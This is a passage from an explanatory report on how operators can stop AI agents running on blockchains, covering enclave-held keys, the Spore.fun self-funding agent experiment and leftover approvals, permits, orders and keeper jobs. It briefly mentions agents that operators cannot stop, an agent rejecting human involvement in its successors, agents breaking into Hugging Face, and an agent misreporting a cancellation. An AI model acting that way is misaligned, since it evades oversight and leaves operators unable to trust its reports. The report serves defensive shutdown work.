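This exclusive control was due to end on 5 November 2024, seven days after launch, when the program would print the account credentials to a log that the human administrator could read. The administrator could then recover the account or pass it to another agent. Nous Research describes only the plan, and Phala's timeline covers only the launch day, so neither confirms that the credentials were released.

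It is also unclear whether the release included the wallet. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions the X and wallet credentials together and describes a single recovery window, which could suggest that the administrator would get both. But Nous Research writes of recovering "the account", and elsewhere that the Ethereum key never leaves the enclave. This wording suggests that a person could log in to X after a week but still could not move the ether. Somebody shutting down a similar agent should check the program's code, because a summary can easily fail to distinguish access to the account from access to the wallet.

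The makers could have stopped the agent at any time. They wrote that they could not tamper with it but could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it". They may also have had a way to stop it without turning off the machine. The AI model ran outside the enclave, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. According to Phala, the settings supplied to the enclave included access credentials for outside services. If OpenRouter's were among them, whoever managed that account could have cut the agent off from its model. Neither method would have let anyone spend the ether.

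The proof of independence was also less complete than the announcement implied. Nous Research said that anybody could reproduce the measurement from the public code, though Phala acknowledged that developers could not yet rebuild the underlying system bit for bit from its source. Outsiders could confirm which software was running and inspect it, but they had to place some trust in the people who had compiled it.

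About an hour and a half after the agent started, a stranger launched a token called TEE, which reached a nominal value of 45 million dollars. As with GOAT, neither the agent nor its makers had issued the token.

### Oasis and Spore.fun

The Nous and Flashbots agent ran on a single machine that its makers could reach, but developers can also place agents in enclaves on other people's computers. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network of computers with enclaves, that lets developers host "trustless" versions of ElizaOS agents. These agents can trade crypto and deploy contracts on Ethereum or on Oasis's own Ethereum-like chain. Oasis's *The Agentic Web* praises tee_hee_he as an early example of a trustworthy and verifiable agent. When an agent hosted this way is shut down, it may leave behind contracts even though its operator never had the key.

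Finding the right machine can also be a problem. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that the owner of a computer in such a network cannot know what is running in its enclave. This is somewhat overstated, since an agent that publishes its attestation discloses its program, but the owner still can't search the enclave for a particular wallet. The operator needs a record of where the agent was deployed and which account rents the space.

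The best evidence of how enclave agents fare in practice comes from Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents had to pay for their own upkeep and produce successors. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala developed it and launched it on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong followed it for four months in *Spore in the Wild* (2025). They studied Solana blockchain records and 17,214 posts by the original agent, and interviewed core developers twice.

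Each Spore agent was an ElizaOS program in one of Phala's enclaves, with its own wallet and X account. It first issued a joke token and paid the rent for its computing from the money the token brought in. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent's program created a new wallet, issued another token and started a successor with slightly altered settings. An agent that did not reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

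The original agent had two successors, named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, the original was still running but its 13 descendants were not. It had about $114,000 in its wallet and a token nominally worth $1.1 million.

Hu and Rong do not give a cause for each extinction, but they describe a hostile market in which traders known as snipers, many of them automated, watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new token the moment it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers. In response, the developers first had the program spread its money over seven possible launches, and later had it abandon any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong consider these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations. The agents were supposed to survive or fail without human help, so the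 experiment is weak evidence that such agents can sustain themselves.

Adam and Eve also show that attestation reveals little about how an agent will behave. They had identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations, Adam was posting that he wanted no human involvement in designing his successors, while Eve welcomed it. Valid attestation quotes would have confirmed that both ran the same program, but no one could have used them to predict either position.

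Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether people could stop a Spore agent. According to their 2025 field study, the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents*, a later paper, Hu and Rong write that even the original developers could neither terminate the agents nor access their keys. The field study is better evidence on termination because it draws on interviews with the developers, whereas the later paper uses Spore.fun only as a brief illustration. The claim about the keys may still be right, since somebody can stop an enclave without being able to read it. The developers could probably end an agent's process but not sign transactions for its wallet.

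The rule about leftover money is therefore important, because under it the program empties the wallet while the key still works. Hu and Rong do not report whether the programs of the 13 extinct agents did this. If an enclave stopped when its rent ran out, any remaining money would have stayed at the agent's address.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

The idea of software that earns its own upkeep is older than Spore.fun. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) reports running such a system on an Ethereum test network in 2022. Because test ether has no monetary value, the trial could show that the code worked but not that the system could earn enough to cover its costs.

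*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its title term as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement. The paper calls such systems a near-term possibility and mentions people who already use agents for trading and freelance work. Even a highly profitable trading agent is not self-sovereign if its operator pays for the server and the model, because the operator can stop paying.

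Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* applies a similar test to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They did not copy their weights (the numbers that make up a model) or try to obtain replacement computing power, so the essay classes them as rogue but not sovereign. It predicts that agents that pay their own bills will appear "sooner or later". Spore.fun's original agent came closer than most to paying its own bills, but its income depended on people speculating in its token.

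An agent that funds itself must pay for transaction gas, server rent and model fees. Gas is so cheap on some chains that an unpaid computing bill is more likely to end the agent. Running out of gas is also much easier to reverse than failing to pay for computing.

### Can a bankrupt agent come back?

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) claims that an AI agent on a blockchain cannot die and "can only go bankrupt". According to the paper, the agent freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction and revives as soon as anyone sends it money, even decades later. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard, but it presents this claim as a fact about existing technology and cites Spore.fun in support.

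Many smart contracts that stopped for lack of funds, such as purchase plans, may resume when somebody tops them up. An agent that has run out of gas can also resume if its server is still running, since its next transaction can go through once the ether arrives.

Sending money to an agent that could not pay for its server is generally not enough to revive it. The blockchain will record the payment to the agent's address, but no agent process is running to notice it. Several other things have to be in place before the agent can act again.

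| Needed for revival | How it can be lost | Would money sent to the wallet restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The host deletes the sealed file, the hardware that can open it fails, or a key service loses its master secret | No |
| Program and saved memory | The host deletes the disk and nobody has a usable copy | No |
| Host with a suitable enclave | The rental ends or the host closes | Only if a host still has the agent's files and restarts it on payment |
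| Access to an AI model | The provider withdraws the model or closes the account | Only if the program is running and can buy access elsewhere |

Some of these losses are less final than others. If the program is public, someone can reinstall it, but without the sealed key it will generate a new key and won't be able to use the old wallet. If only the memory is lost, the agent may restart with access to its money but no record of what it was doing. A replacement model may behave differently from the original. An updated program may be unable to unseal the old key unless its designers provided for upgrades.

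Hu's other work also counts against the strong form of the claim. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong list six layers that an agent depends on, from physical cables to its own software, and acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. Their study of Spore.fun records 13 extinctions and no revivals. A bankrupt agent can come back only while its key, its files and a willing host still exist. That depends largely on how long the host keeps a customer's data after they stop paying, and an ordinary rental host seems unlikely to keep it for decades.

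Still, while the server is running, draining an enclave agent's wallet is no safer a way to stop it than draining any other agent's wallet, because a refill lets the agent resume where it left off.

### When the key is lost

Suppose the trading agent from the opening example had kept its key in an enclave. On Thursday the operator switches off the rented machine, and the host deletes the machine's disk, which held the only sealed copy of the key. The agent can no longer make decisions or sign anything. But the contract still holds 3,000 dollars, and it accepts a cancellation only from the agent's address. Outside callers trigger the purchases on the next three Mondays, and the ether goes to a wallet that nobody can spend from. The plan then ends, and the operator has lost all 3,000 dollars.

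A contract without an end date could run for much longer. If the agent deployed one and made its own address the only administrator, nobody can use the commands to pause the contract or withdraw its money, although they are still in the code. The contract will keep running as long as people call it and it has any funds it needs.

Losing a wallet's key blocks only actions that need a new signature. Token approvals and orders that the agent signed earlier still work, and they may also apply to money that arrives later.

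In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong warn that regulators might find and punish the people who deployed a rogue agent and still be unable to stop it. Even an operator who is willing to cancel a contract may have no way to do so. In that case, only outsiders, such as the issuer of a stablecoin, might be able to intervene.

The operator should therefore find out what the agent's program can still do before cutting power to the enclave. The program may have a command that revokes permissions, withdraws money or transfers an admin role, or it may release its credentials after a fixed time, as the Nous and Flashbots program was designed to do. While the enclave is running, these functions may be the only way to get a valid signature. If the program has none of them, leaving the enclave on only gives the agent more time to act.

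After the machine is off, the operator also needs to know whether the key can still be recovered. A backup of the sealed file may still open on the original hardware, and a key service may supply the same key to a new copy of the program. The host should be able to confirm which files it has deleted and whether its service could supply the key again. Without that confirmation, somebody might still be able to restart the agent with control of the same wallet.

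## Listing what an agent has left on the blockchain

The operator next has to list what needs cancelling, whether they hold the signing key or depend on an enclave to sign. For each item, they have to find out how it works, who can cancel it, and whether it stays active after the agent process and the key are gone. They should keep the key until they have done this, because many cancellations need it.

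### Token approvals

Most tokens on Ethereum follow the *ERC-20* standard (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015). Each token's contract records its holders' balances and their allowances, which are the amounts other addresses may take from those balances. To set an allowance, the owner calls the function approve with a spender's address and an amount. The spender can then move the owner's tokens by calling transferFrom, without another signature from the owner.

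Suppose an agent holds 600 units of a token and approves an exchange contract for 1,000. The contract can take 600 today and the other 400 when more tokens arrive next month, in any number of withdrawals. If the owner calls approve again for the same spender, the new amount replaces the old one, so approving zero revokes the permission. Otherwise, according to Revoke.cash's *How to Revoke Token Approvals and Permissions*, the approval stays active indefinitely.

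Many applications ask for an unlimited approval so that the owner pays gas for approval only once, according to Revoke.cash's *What Are EIP2612 Permit Signatures?*. "Unlimited" means the largest number the contract can store. Many token contracts don't reduce an allowance of that size as tokens are spent, so it never runs out.

Each successful approval produces an Approval event, a public log entry with the owner, the spender and the amount. An investigator can search for every Approval event with the agent's address as owner. Blockscout's *You Forgot the Dapp, But Your Wallet Didn’t* shows where to find these events on a block explorer. The spender may have used part of the allowance since, so the investigator should also look up the current allowance in the token contract. NFTs, which are tokens for distinct items, need a separate search, because approving a spender for a whole collection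 produces a different event.

Reading the transactions the agent sent is not enough, because somebody else can submit an approval that the agent signed, and a spender takes tokens in its own transaction. Blockscout points out that many reported thefts therefore show no suspicious outgoing transaction from the victim.

Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* puts thefts through approvals at more than $356 million since 2020. That total overstates the danger from forgotten approvals because it includes thefts from people whom hijacked websites tricked into granting new ones. Revoke.cash also sells a tool for checking exposure to these thefts. One theft that did rely on forgotten approvals involved BarnBridge, a decentralised-finance platform that shut down in 2023. In July 2026 an attacker cheaply bought control of its abandoned governance system, used it to take over some of the platform's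 contracts, and took about $777,000 from wallets with leftover approvals. An approval that is harmless when a platform shuts down can therefore become dangerous years later if somebody new gains control of the spender.

An emptied wallet can lose new money almost immediately. According to Revoke.cash, bots still monitor wallets that approved the faulty trading contract Swap0x and take new deposits within one block, about twelve seconds on Ethereum.

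Some approvals go through Permit2, a contract from the exchange developer Uniswap that handles approvals for many applications. The owner approves Permit2 on the token contract, and Permit2 keeps its own list of who may take how much and until when, as Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* explains. A search of the token contract shows only Permit2 as the spender, so the investigator must search Permit2's list to find the applications. Revoking the token's approval of Permit2 blocks them all, but any of their approvals that have not expired will work again if the owner later approves Permit2 for something else.

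### Session keys and account delegations

The owner of a smart-contract account can give an agent a session key instead of full control. Many of these accounts follow ERC-4337, a standard under which outside parties submit the account's signed instructions and the account or a sponsor repays their gas fees. An add-on called a validator checks which key signed and what that key may do. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) gives the example of a key that can use one contract and spend up to 100 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, within 24 hours. Alchemy also offers a root permission, which allows everything, and describes granting it as very dangerous.

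A session key works until it expires or the owner sends a transaction to remove it. Ending the agent process doesn't affect the key, so anyone with a copy can keep signing. Destroying the last copy makes the key unusable. If the operator destroys the owner's key instead, the session key still works, and nobody can remove it before it expires unless the account has another owner.

The investigator should look up the installed validators and their permissions in the account's own records. The investigator should also check expired keys, because a key may have approved a spender while it was valid, and that approval remains until the owner revokes it.

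Some wallet services check an agent's permissions on their own servers before signing, so a search of the blockchain won't find those permissions. Alchemy lists Turnkey, Cobo and one of its own products as examples. It recommends this method for cutting off an agent because the operator can revoke a session immediately, whereas removing an on-chain session key means waiting for the network to process a transaction. Revoking a session is faster, but it only prevents new signatures. The operator has to separately cancel any approvals and orders that the service has already signed.

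The TON blockchain has a wallet contract that separates the owner's control from the agent's. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent's private key is in a settings registry on the agent's machine, and the owner can replace that key, set it to zero or withdraw the funds. An operator who loses the agent's key therefore still controls the wallet. TON describes the contracts as an unaudited developer preview, so an operator should test that revoking the key works before relying on it.

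Since Ethereum's upgrade of May 2025, a key-controlled address can delegate to a contract. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The holder of the account's key signs an authorisation that names a contract. Anyone can then include the authorisation in a transaction and pay the gas. The network stores a pointer to the contract at the account's address. From then on, any call to the address runs the contract's code, which has unrestricted access to the account. The pointer has no expiry date, and it stays in place even if the rest of the transaction fails.

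To find a delegation, the investigator uses the standard query eth_getCode to request the code stored at the address. The query returns nothing for an ordinary address and 23 bytes for a delegated one, the last 20 of which are the contract's address. Removing the delegation requires a new authorisation for the zero address, signed with the account's key. Chainstack, which provides access to blockchain networks, warns that this leaves data from the old contract in the account. If the account delegates to the same contract again, session keys recorded in that data might work again.

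### Signed transactions that nobody has sent

Every transaction from a key-controlled address has a serial number, called a nonce. The numbers start at 0 on each blockchain, and the network processes an address's transactions in order, using each number only once. If an agent has signed transaction 57 but nobody has sent it, the signature stays valid until the address uses that number. To void it, the operator sends a different transaction with the same number, such as a payment of zero ether to the agent's own address, and waits for the network to process it. If the agent's version is already in the queue, the replacement has to offer a higher fee.

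An operator can also make an old signed transaction valid by accident. Suppose the account's next transaction number is 57, and the agent's files contain signed transactions numbered 57 and 60. The operator revokes three approvals, which uses up 57, 58 and 59. The agent's transaction 57 is now void, but its transaction 60 is next in line, and anyone with a copy can send it. The operator has to use up number 60 as well to void that transaction.

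An unsent EIP-7702 authorisation depends on the same counter, so using up its nonce voids it too. But if the signer sets its chain ID to 0, the authorisation is valid on every chain, and using up the nonce on Ethereum doesn't void it on Base. It becomes usable there as soon as the address's counter on Base reaches the authorisation's nonce. Smart-contract accounts have their own counters, and an ERC-4337 account can run several in parallel.

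### Signed approvals and orders

Token permits don't use the account's transaction counter. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) extends ERC-20 so that an owner can approve a spender with a signed message, called a permit, instead of a transaction. Anyone may submit the permit to the token contract, which sets the allowance if the deadline has not passed and the permit has the owner's next permit number for that token. The signer can choose a deadline so distant that the permit effectively never expires.

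Revoking an approval does not cancel a signed permit that hasn't been submitted, because the approve function doesn't advance the permit counter. Even after an operator sets every allowance to zero, somebody could submit an old permit and restore one. To prevent this, the owner has to submit another permit with the same number, such as one that sets the allowance to zero. If the agent signed several permits in sequence, the operator has to use up each number.

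Revoke.cash's *Ethereum Permit Signature Checker* lists the tokens for which an address could have signed permits. It cannot detect whether the address actually signed any, because an unsubmitted signature leaves no record on the blockchain. Once somebody submits a permit, it produces the usual Approval event, and the owner can revoke it like any other approval.

An agent may also have signed orders to trade. On the exchange CoW Protocol, the owner signs the conditions of a trade, and outside firms called solvers look for the best way to execute it. The owner can ask the exchange to remove an order from its books for free, but has to trust the exchange to do it. Cancelling on-chain costs gas but guarantees that nobody can execute the order. It requires the order's ID and the wallet that placed it.

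CoW Protocol's *Order Management* notes that an order's signature remains valid on the blockchain after a free cancellation. Cancelling on-chain typically uses 45,000 to 60,000 units of gas, which costs $4.50 to $6 at the fairly high gas price in CoW Protocol's example. The free method also requires a message signed with the order's key, so an operator who has lost the key can use neither method.

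How well a free cancellation works depends on the exchange. KyberSwap has to co-sign every trade, so it can block an order by refusing to sign, according to its *Cancel an Order*. The NFT marketplace OpenSea stops issuing the signatures that buyers need, but a buyer who already has one can still use it for up to five minutes, according to OpenSea's *Cancel an order*. An operator who checks after one minute could wrongly conclude that the order can no longer be filled.

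Orders usually need separate cancellation because of how exchanges number them. An agent may have ten orders open at once without knowing which will execute first. If the contract accepted only the next number in sequence, nine would have to wait. Permit2 therefore lets the signer choose any unused number out of 2<sup>256</sup>. It tracks used numbers with on-off switches in groups of 256, according to Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*. Executing an order turns on its switch, and the contract rejects any later message with that number. The owner can void orders by turning on their switches in advance, using a function described in ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit*.

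Voiding one order leaves the others valid, and there are too many possible order numbers to void them all, so the operator has to know which ones the agent used. Some exchange contracts also have a master counter that lets the owner cancel every open order at once, so it is worth checking for one.

An operator who doesn't know the numbers can still revoke the approval that lets the exchange or Permit2 take the token. This blocks every order that sells the token, including orders nobody has found. The block lasts only while the approval stays at zero, so an unsent permit for the same spender could undo it.

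### Recurring purchases, payment streams and timelocks

Arrangements that run inside a contract are easier to find, because the agent usually had to call the contract to set them up. The investigator can list every contract that the agent's addresses called and check whether each still has an open position or plan for the agent.

Some recurring purchase plans take the money in advance, as in the opening case, while others use an approval to withdraw it at each purchase. Revoke.cash reports that Bitmor, a Bitcoin investment platform on Base, used approvals for its regular purchases. In May 2026 attackers took over the feature's admin wallet and stole about $7,000 from users with active plans. Revoking the approval stops this type of plan, but the plan may stay on record and resume after a new approval. When attackers stole about $3.6 million through Arcadia Finance's automation services, the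 platform told users to revoke their approvals and also disable any active automations. The operator should list the plan, the approval and any keeper job that triggers the plan as separate items.

A payment stream releases money to a recipient gradually. Suppose an agent puts 1,200 dollars into a 30-day stream that pays 40 dollars a day. If the stream is cancellable and the operator cancels it after ten days, the recipient keeps 400 dollars and the other 800 return to the sender. If the stream is non-cancellable, the sender cannot recover the money through the contract, and the recipient will get all 1,200. The agent is then not fully shut down until the last payment falls due, and the operator can do little except note the date. Other streams draw on the sender's balance as they pay out, so they stop if it runs out, though some resume after a deposit.

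Many governance systems use a timelock, a contract that delays approved proposals so that users have warning of changes such as a new fee or a transfer from the treasury. Someone with the right to propose queues the instruction, and the timelock records the earliest time it can run. After that time, anyone with the right to execute can trigger it.

The investigator can find queued instructions in the timelock's event log. Revoking the agent's right to propose new instructions generally doesn't affect those already queued, so someone with the right to cancel has to remove each one. The agent's own address may hold that right, but many projects also give it to a committee or a security team, which can act even if the agent's key no longer exists.

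### Contracts the agent deployed

Some agents routinely deploy contracts. Marino and Juels mention an ElizaOS agent called Token Launcher, which issues joke tokens and manages their trading pools. A contract deployed directly from a key-controlled address is easy to find, because the transaction has no recipient and a block explorer labels it as a contract creation. The operator can also compute the new contract's address from the deployer's address and the transaction number (nonce).

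Agents often deploy contracts through a factory, a contract that creates other contracts on request. The agent's transaction then looks like an ordinary call, and the new contract appears only among the transaction's internal steps, which most explorers list on a separate tab. A delegated account can also create a contract during a call that somebody else made, so the operator should check the account's internal steps as well as its own transactions.

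The operator then has to find each contract's admin roles. If the deployer published the source code, the operator can read which functions pause the contract, withdraw its money or replace its code, and which address may call each one. Otherwise, someone has to work from the compiled program, which is slower and less certain. Many contracts have a function named owner that returns the current administrator. Others keep several roles in a table and record every change as an event. Contracts with replaceable code often have a separate upgrade administrator. The agent may have transferred a role since deployment, so the operator should look up the current holder.

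A pause function may cover only part of a contract, and whoever can pause it can usually restart it. The trading service SwapNet paused its contracts after a theft of about $13.4 million in January 2026, but Revoke.cash still advises users to revoke their approvals because SwapNet can restart them. The contracts of the stablecoin project Seneca have no pause function, and any remaining approvals to them can still be exploited.

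Deleting a contract is rarely an option either. Older contracts may include a self-destruct function, but Buterin and colleagues note that on Ethereum this now deletes a contract only when called in the transaction that created it. An operator who finds such a function in an agent's contract should not expect it to remove the code.

The operator should also look for duplicate contracts. In April 2025 the developer platform thirdweb fixed a flaw in a contract for moving tokens between chains, but left an older deployment of the same code running. Attackers drained about $34,000 through the old deployment before thirdweb disabled it in December. An agent that tries a deployment several times can also leave overlooked copies running, particularly if its operator records only the last address.

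### Money and keys passed to other agents

Transfers to other agents appear on a block explorer like any other payment. If the money went to an independent service, the payment is complete and there is nothing to cancel. If it went to a helper agent that the first agent started or instructed, the helper may still be acting on those instructions and needs its own inventory. Spore.fun's agents, for example, created wallets for their successors by design. The address alone doesn't show whether the recipient is a service or a helper. Marino and Juels add that tumblers, services that mix many users' money, make such transfers harder to trace.

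An agent can also send a key to another agent in a message, which leaves no trace on the blockchain until somebody uses the key. If the agent shared a session key, the operator can remove it from the smart-contract account. If it shared a full key, the operator has to cancel what the agent arranged and move everything to a new address, as with a leaked key.

### What a block explorer cannot show

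A block explorer only lists activity for the addresses somebody enters, and an agent may have generated addresses that its operator never recorded. Many wallets compute a series of addresses from one secret phrase, so the operator should check the later addresses as well as the first. Payments from known addresses can also reveal unrecorded ones, especially small transfers of ether to cover gas.

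The operator also has to repeat the search on every chain in the agent's settings and any other chain the agent moved funds to. Searching Solana requires separate tools. OpenSea's *Get order cancellation actions* notes that a Solana order is on the blockchain as soon as it is created, whereas many Ethereum orders exist only as signatures in an exchange's database.

Unsent transactions, permits and off-chain orders are therefore the largest gap, since a block explorer shows only what the network has processed. The operator's own logs are the best way to fill that gap, because a good log shows what the agent signed. The operator should copy the logs before wiping the server, then check whether each signature in them was used in a transaction on the blockchain, has expired or was cancelled. Any other signature may still be usable, and its log entry may contain the order ID or nonce needed to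 cancel it.

A transaction on the blockchain with no entry in the log suggests that another copy of the agent is running or that somebody else has the key.

The log should come from the signing software, because the model's own account can be wrong. For example, an agent may report that it cancelled an order when the transaction failed. A wallet provider's signing records are better still, because the agent can't edit them. If the signing records are incomplete, the operator can't show that no signed orders remain. Revoking approvals and keeping the old addresses empty will limit what any remaining orders can take, but the inventory should still list those possible orders as unresolved.

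In the table, "the key" means the key of the address that made the arrangement. The third column assumes that every copy of that key is gone.

| Leftover | Works after the process ends? | Works without the key? | Who can cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token approval | Yes | Yes | The address that gave it |
| On-chain session key | Yes, until it expires, if a copy exists | Yes, if only the owner's key is gone; no, if the session key is gone | The account's owner |
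| Session with a wallet service | Yes, until it expires, if a copy of the credential exists | No, if the service has lost the wallet's key | The customer or the service |
| EIP-7702 delegation | Yes | Yes | The account's key |
| Signed, unsent transaction | Yes, if a copy exists | Yes | The account's key, by using up the nonce |
| Unsent token permit | Yes, until its deadline | Yes | The owner's key, by using up the permit number |
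| Off-chain signed order | Yes, until it expires | Yes | The key that signed it; on some exchanges, the exchange can also block it |
| Recurring purchase | Yes, while money or an approval remains | Yes | The address that set it up; sometimes the contract's admin |
| Cancellable payment stream | Yes | Yes | Usually the sender |
| Non-cancellable payment stream | Yes, until it has paid out | Yes | Nobody, as a rule |
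| Action queued in a timelock | Yes | Yes | Any address with the right to cancel |
| Contract the agent deployed | Yes, when somebody calls it | Yes | The holder of a suitable admin role; nobody if there is none |
| Money sent to another agent | Yes, if that agent is still running | Yes | Whoever controls the receiving address |
| Full key passed to another agent | Yes | Yes, because the other agent has a copy | Nobody; the operator can only move the assets |

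## What triggers the next action, and who pays for it

The operator next has to find out who will call each contract on the list. They can then judge how soon the next action is likely to happen and whether dismissing the caller would prevent it.

The operator can start with the contract's history on a block explorer. If the same address has triggered every purchase, it probably belongs to an automation service that somebody hired. If a different address appears each week, the contract probably pays a reward that strangers compete for. The history only shows past callers, so the operator should also read the contract's code to see which addresses may call it.

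### How a Chainlink upkeep works

For several years, the best-known keeper for hire was Chainlink Automation, which called each registered job an upkeep. Chainlink is a network of independently run computers, called nodes, that supplies blockchains with prices and other outside data. It has its own token, LINK. Chainlink announced that Automation would close in the summer of 2026, but an agent's records may still contain upkeeps from before then, and the services that replaced it work similarly.

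If the trading agent from the opening example had used Chainlink to trigger its weekly purchase, it would first have registered the job, which Chainlink calls an upkeep. The registration records which contract to call, how much gas each call may use and which address administers the upkeep, and the agent pays in some LINK as a starting balance. All of this goes into the registry, a contract that lists the upkeeps for one blockchain. Chainlink also deploys a small separate contract for each upkeep, called a forwarder, which passes the registry's calls to the agent's contract.

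The nodes then check the job at intervals. According to Chainlink, they run a function named checkUpkeep on their own computers, without sending a transaction. For the weekly purchase, that function would check whether seven days have passed. Other upkeeps wait for an event on the blockchain or a condition the developer wrote, such as a price. These checks leave no trace on the blockchain, so an upkeep that has done nothing visible for months may still be active.

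When the condition is met, a node sends a transaction that calls a second function, performUpkeep, which makes the purchase. According to Chainlink's *Automation Billing and Costs*, if the transaction isn't confirmed within the next few blocks, the node replaces it with one that offers a higher gas price, and keeps doing so until one is confirmed. An operator therefore can't rely on a busy network to delay the purchase for long.

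Finally, the registry deducts a fee from the upkeep's LINK balance, not from the agent's wallet. Emptying the wallet therefore would not stop the calls, and it would make the purchase fail only if the plan drew the purchase money from that wallet.

### What each call cost, and how long a balance lasted

The fee covers the gas, a percentage for the nodes, and a fixed amount of extra gas for passing the call through the registry. For the last version of the registry, Chainlink gives this formula:

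fee in LINK = (gas price × gas used × (1 + premium) + gas price × overhead) ÷ price of one LINK

The gas price and the price of one LINK are both given in the chain's own currency. The premium is the percentage paid to the nodes. Chainlink's *Supported Blockchain Networks* lists it as 20 per cent on Ethereum, 50 on Base, 70 on Polygon and 100 on Gnosis. Chainlink charged nothing for registration or off-chain checks.

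Chainlink's example is a call on Polygon, a low-cost chain whose currency was then called MATIC. The call used 110,051 units of gas at about 183 billionths of a MATIC each, the overhead was 80,000 units, and one LINK cost about 7.3 MATIC. Chainlink adds the gas used and the overhead, multiplies the total by 1.7 for the premium, and gets a fee of 0.008077 LINK. The formula, however, applies the premium only to the gas used, which would give about 0.0067 LINK. The example may predate the formula.

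At 0.008077 LINK per call, a balance of 10 LINK pays for about 1,238 calls. The table compares this with a hypothetical case on Ethereum that uses the same amounts of gas, with a gas price of 10 billionths of an ether per unit, a premium of 20 per cent and an exchange rate of 200 LINK to the ether. Each call then costs about 0.42 LINK, so 10 LINK pays for 23 calls.

| One call every | 10 LINK lasts, Polygon example | 10 LINK lasts, Ethereum case |
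|---|---|---|
| Hour | 52 days | 23 hours |
| Day | 3.4 years | 23 days |
| Week | 23.7 years | 23 weeks |

These figures are historical and assume constant prices. They also slightly overstate how long the upkeep would run, because Chainlink's nodes stopped serving an upkeep once its balance fell below a minimum. That minimum was an estimate of what one call would cost during a spike in gas prices. If the agent had set a gas limit of 500,000 units on Polygon, where Chainlink allowed for a threefold spike, the gas portion of that minimum would have been about 0.04 LINK at the example's prices, or roughly the cost of five of the 1,238 ordinary calls.

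So on a chain with low fees, waiting for the balance to run out was rarely a practical way to stop an upkeep. The weekly plan in the opening example would have spent its 3,000 dollars long before it used one LINK.

### Who could cancel an upkeep

Only the upkeep's administrator can cancel it, according to Chainlink's *Cancel an Upkeep and Withdraw Funds*. If the agent registered the upkeep with its own address as administrator, the operator needs the agent's signing key to cancel it.

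Cancelling an upkeep and recovering its LINK takes two transactions. The administrator calls the registry's cancelUpkeep function with the upkeep's ID number, waits for a delay that differs from chain to chain, and then calls withdrawFunds to send the remaining LINK to any address. A withdrawal before the delay ends will fail. The nodes may still make calls during the delay, so if the next action is close, it is safer to cancel the plan in the target contract first. Chainlink keeps 0.1 LINK if the upkeep has spent less than that in its lifetime, so an unused upkeep with 5 LINK returns 4.9.

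The operator can find the ID without the key. Chainlink offers a lookup tool that lists the upkeeps for any administrator address, and the operator should try every address the agent is known to have used. To find upkeeps with a different administrator, the operator can search the agent's outgoing payments for LINK sent to Chainlink's registration contracts, whose addresses Chainlink publishes for each chain.

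Without the administrator's key, nobody can stop the upkeep by withdrawing its LINK, because withdrawal is possible only after cancellation. But Chainlink lets anyone pay into any upkeep, so a nearly empty balance doesn't guarantee that the job will end. A stranger who profits from the agent's purchases could keep the upkeep funded for years at Polygon's prices.

Cancelling the upkeep may also leave the contract open to other callers. Chainlink's ready-made contract for timer-based upkeeps accepted calls from third parties until 11 December 2025, when Chainlink released a version that only the upkeep's own forwarder can call and recommended that users replace the older ones. A third party who calls an older timer contract could therefore still trigger its action after the operator has cancelled the upkeep. In the old version, a call with too little gas could also move the timer forward without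 carrying out the action, so a timer that has advanced doesn't prove that a purchase took place.

### ElizaOS and Gelato

Chainlink's main rival was Gelato, which ran similar jobs under the names Automate and, later, Web3 Functions. Its link to AI agents was more direct than Chainlink's. elizaOS's *Gelato* describes a partnership that let agents built with ElizaOS set up Gelato jobs through an add-on. The sample code creates an automation on the Arbitrum blockchain that swaps ether for another token once a price reaches 1,500.

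An agent that ran this code would have relied on Gelato to decide when to trade. Gelato would have kept watching the price even if the operator had switched off the agent's server the next day. According to the same page, ElizaOS also built in Gelato Relay in January 2025. This service pays the gas on a user's behalf, so an agent with no ether could still have sent transactions. The page is promotional, and a code sample in a partner listing is not evidence that any agent used it. Still, the listing gives operators of older ElizaOS agents a good reason to search their agents' settings for Gelato.

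Gelato split control with its users much as Chainlink did. Users created and cancelled jobs through a contract on the blockchain, and Gelato executed them, according to Gelato's *Supported Networks*. By default, Gelato sent each user's transactions through an address reserved for that user. A developer could write a contract that accepted calls only from this address, and this restriction became important when the service closed.

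### The closures of 2026

Both services had closing dates in 2026:

| Service | Announced closing date |
|---|---|
| Gelato Web3 Functions | 31 March |
| Chainlink Automation, versions 1.x | 30 June |
| Chainlink Automation, version 2.1 | 31 July |

The date for Gelato's closure comes from *Migrate from Gelato Functions*, published by KeeperHub, a competitor selling a replacement. Gelato's own list of supported networks had no closing notice in late May, almost two months after that date. This is weak evidence that the service was still running, since companies often leave old documentation online. In *Integration of Chainlink CRE into Aave Robot*, BGD Labs, a contractor for the lending platform Aave, reports moving jobs off Gelato because Gelato was ending its automation service. That confirms the closure but not the date.

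The Chainlink dates come from Chainlink itself, which also scheduled three interruptions in July: four hours on the 15th, eight hours on the 22nd, and 24 hours from the morning of the 27th. Chainlink didn't explain these, but it had done the same in June before closing a sister service, Functions, saying that the interruptions would help users notice which of their subscriptions were still active. Somebody checking an agent on 27 July could easily have concluded that its upkeep had stopped for good, when it might have started again on the 28th.

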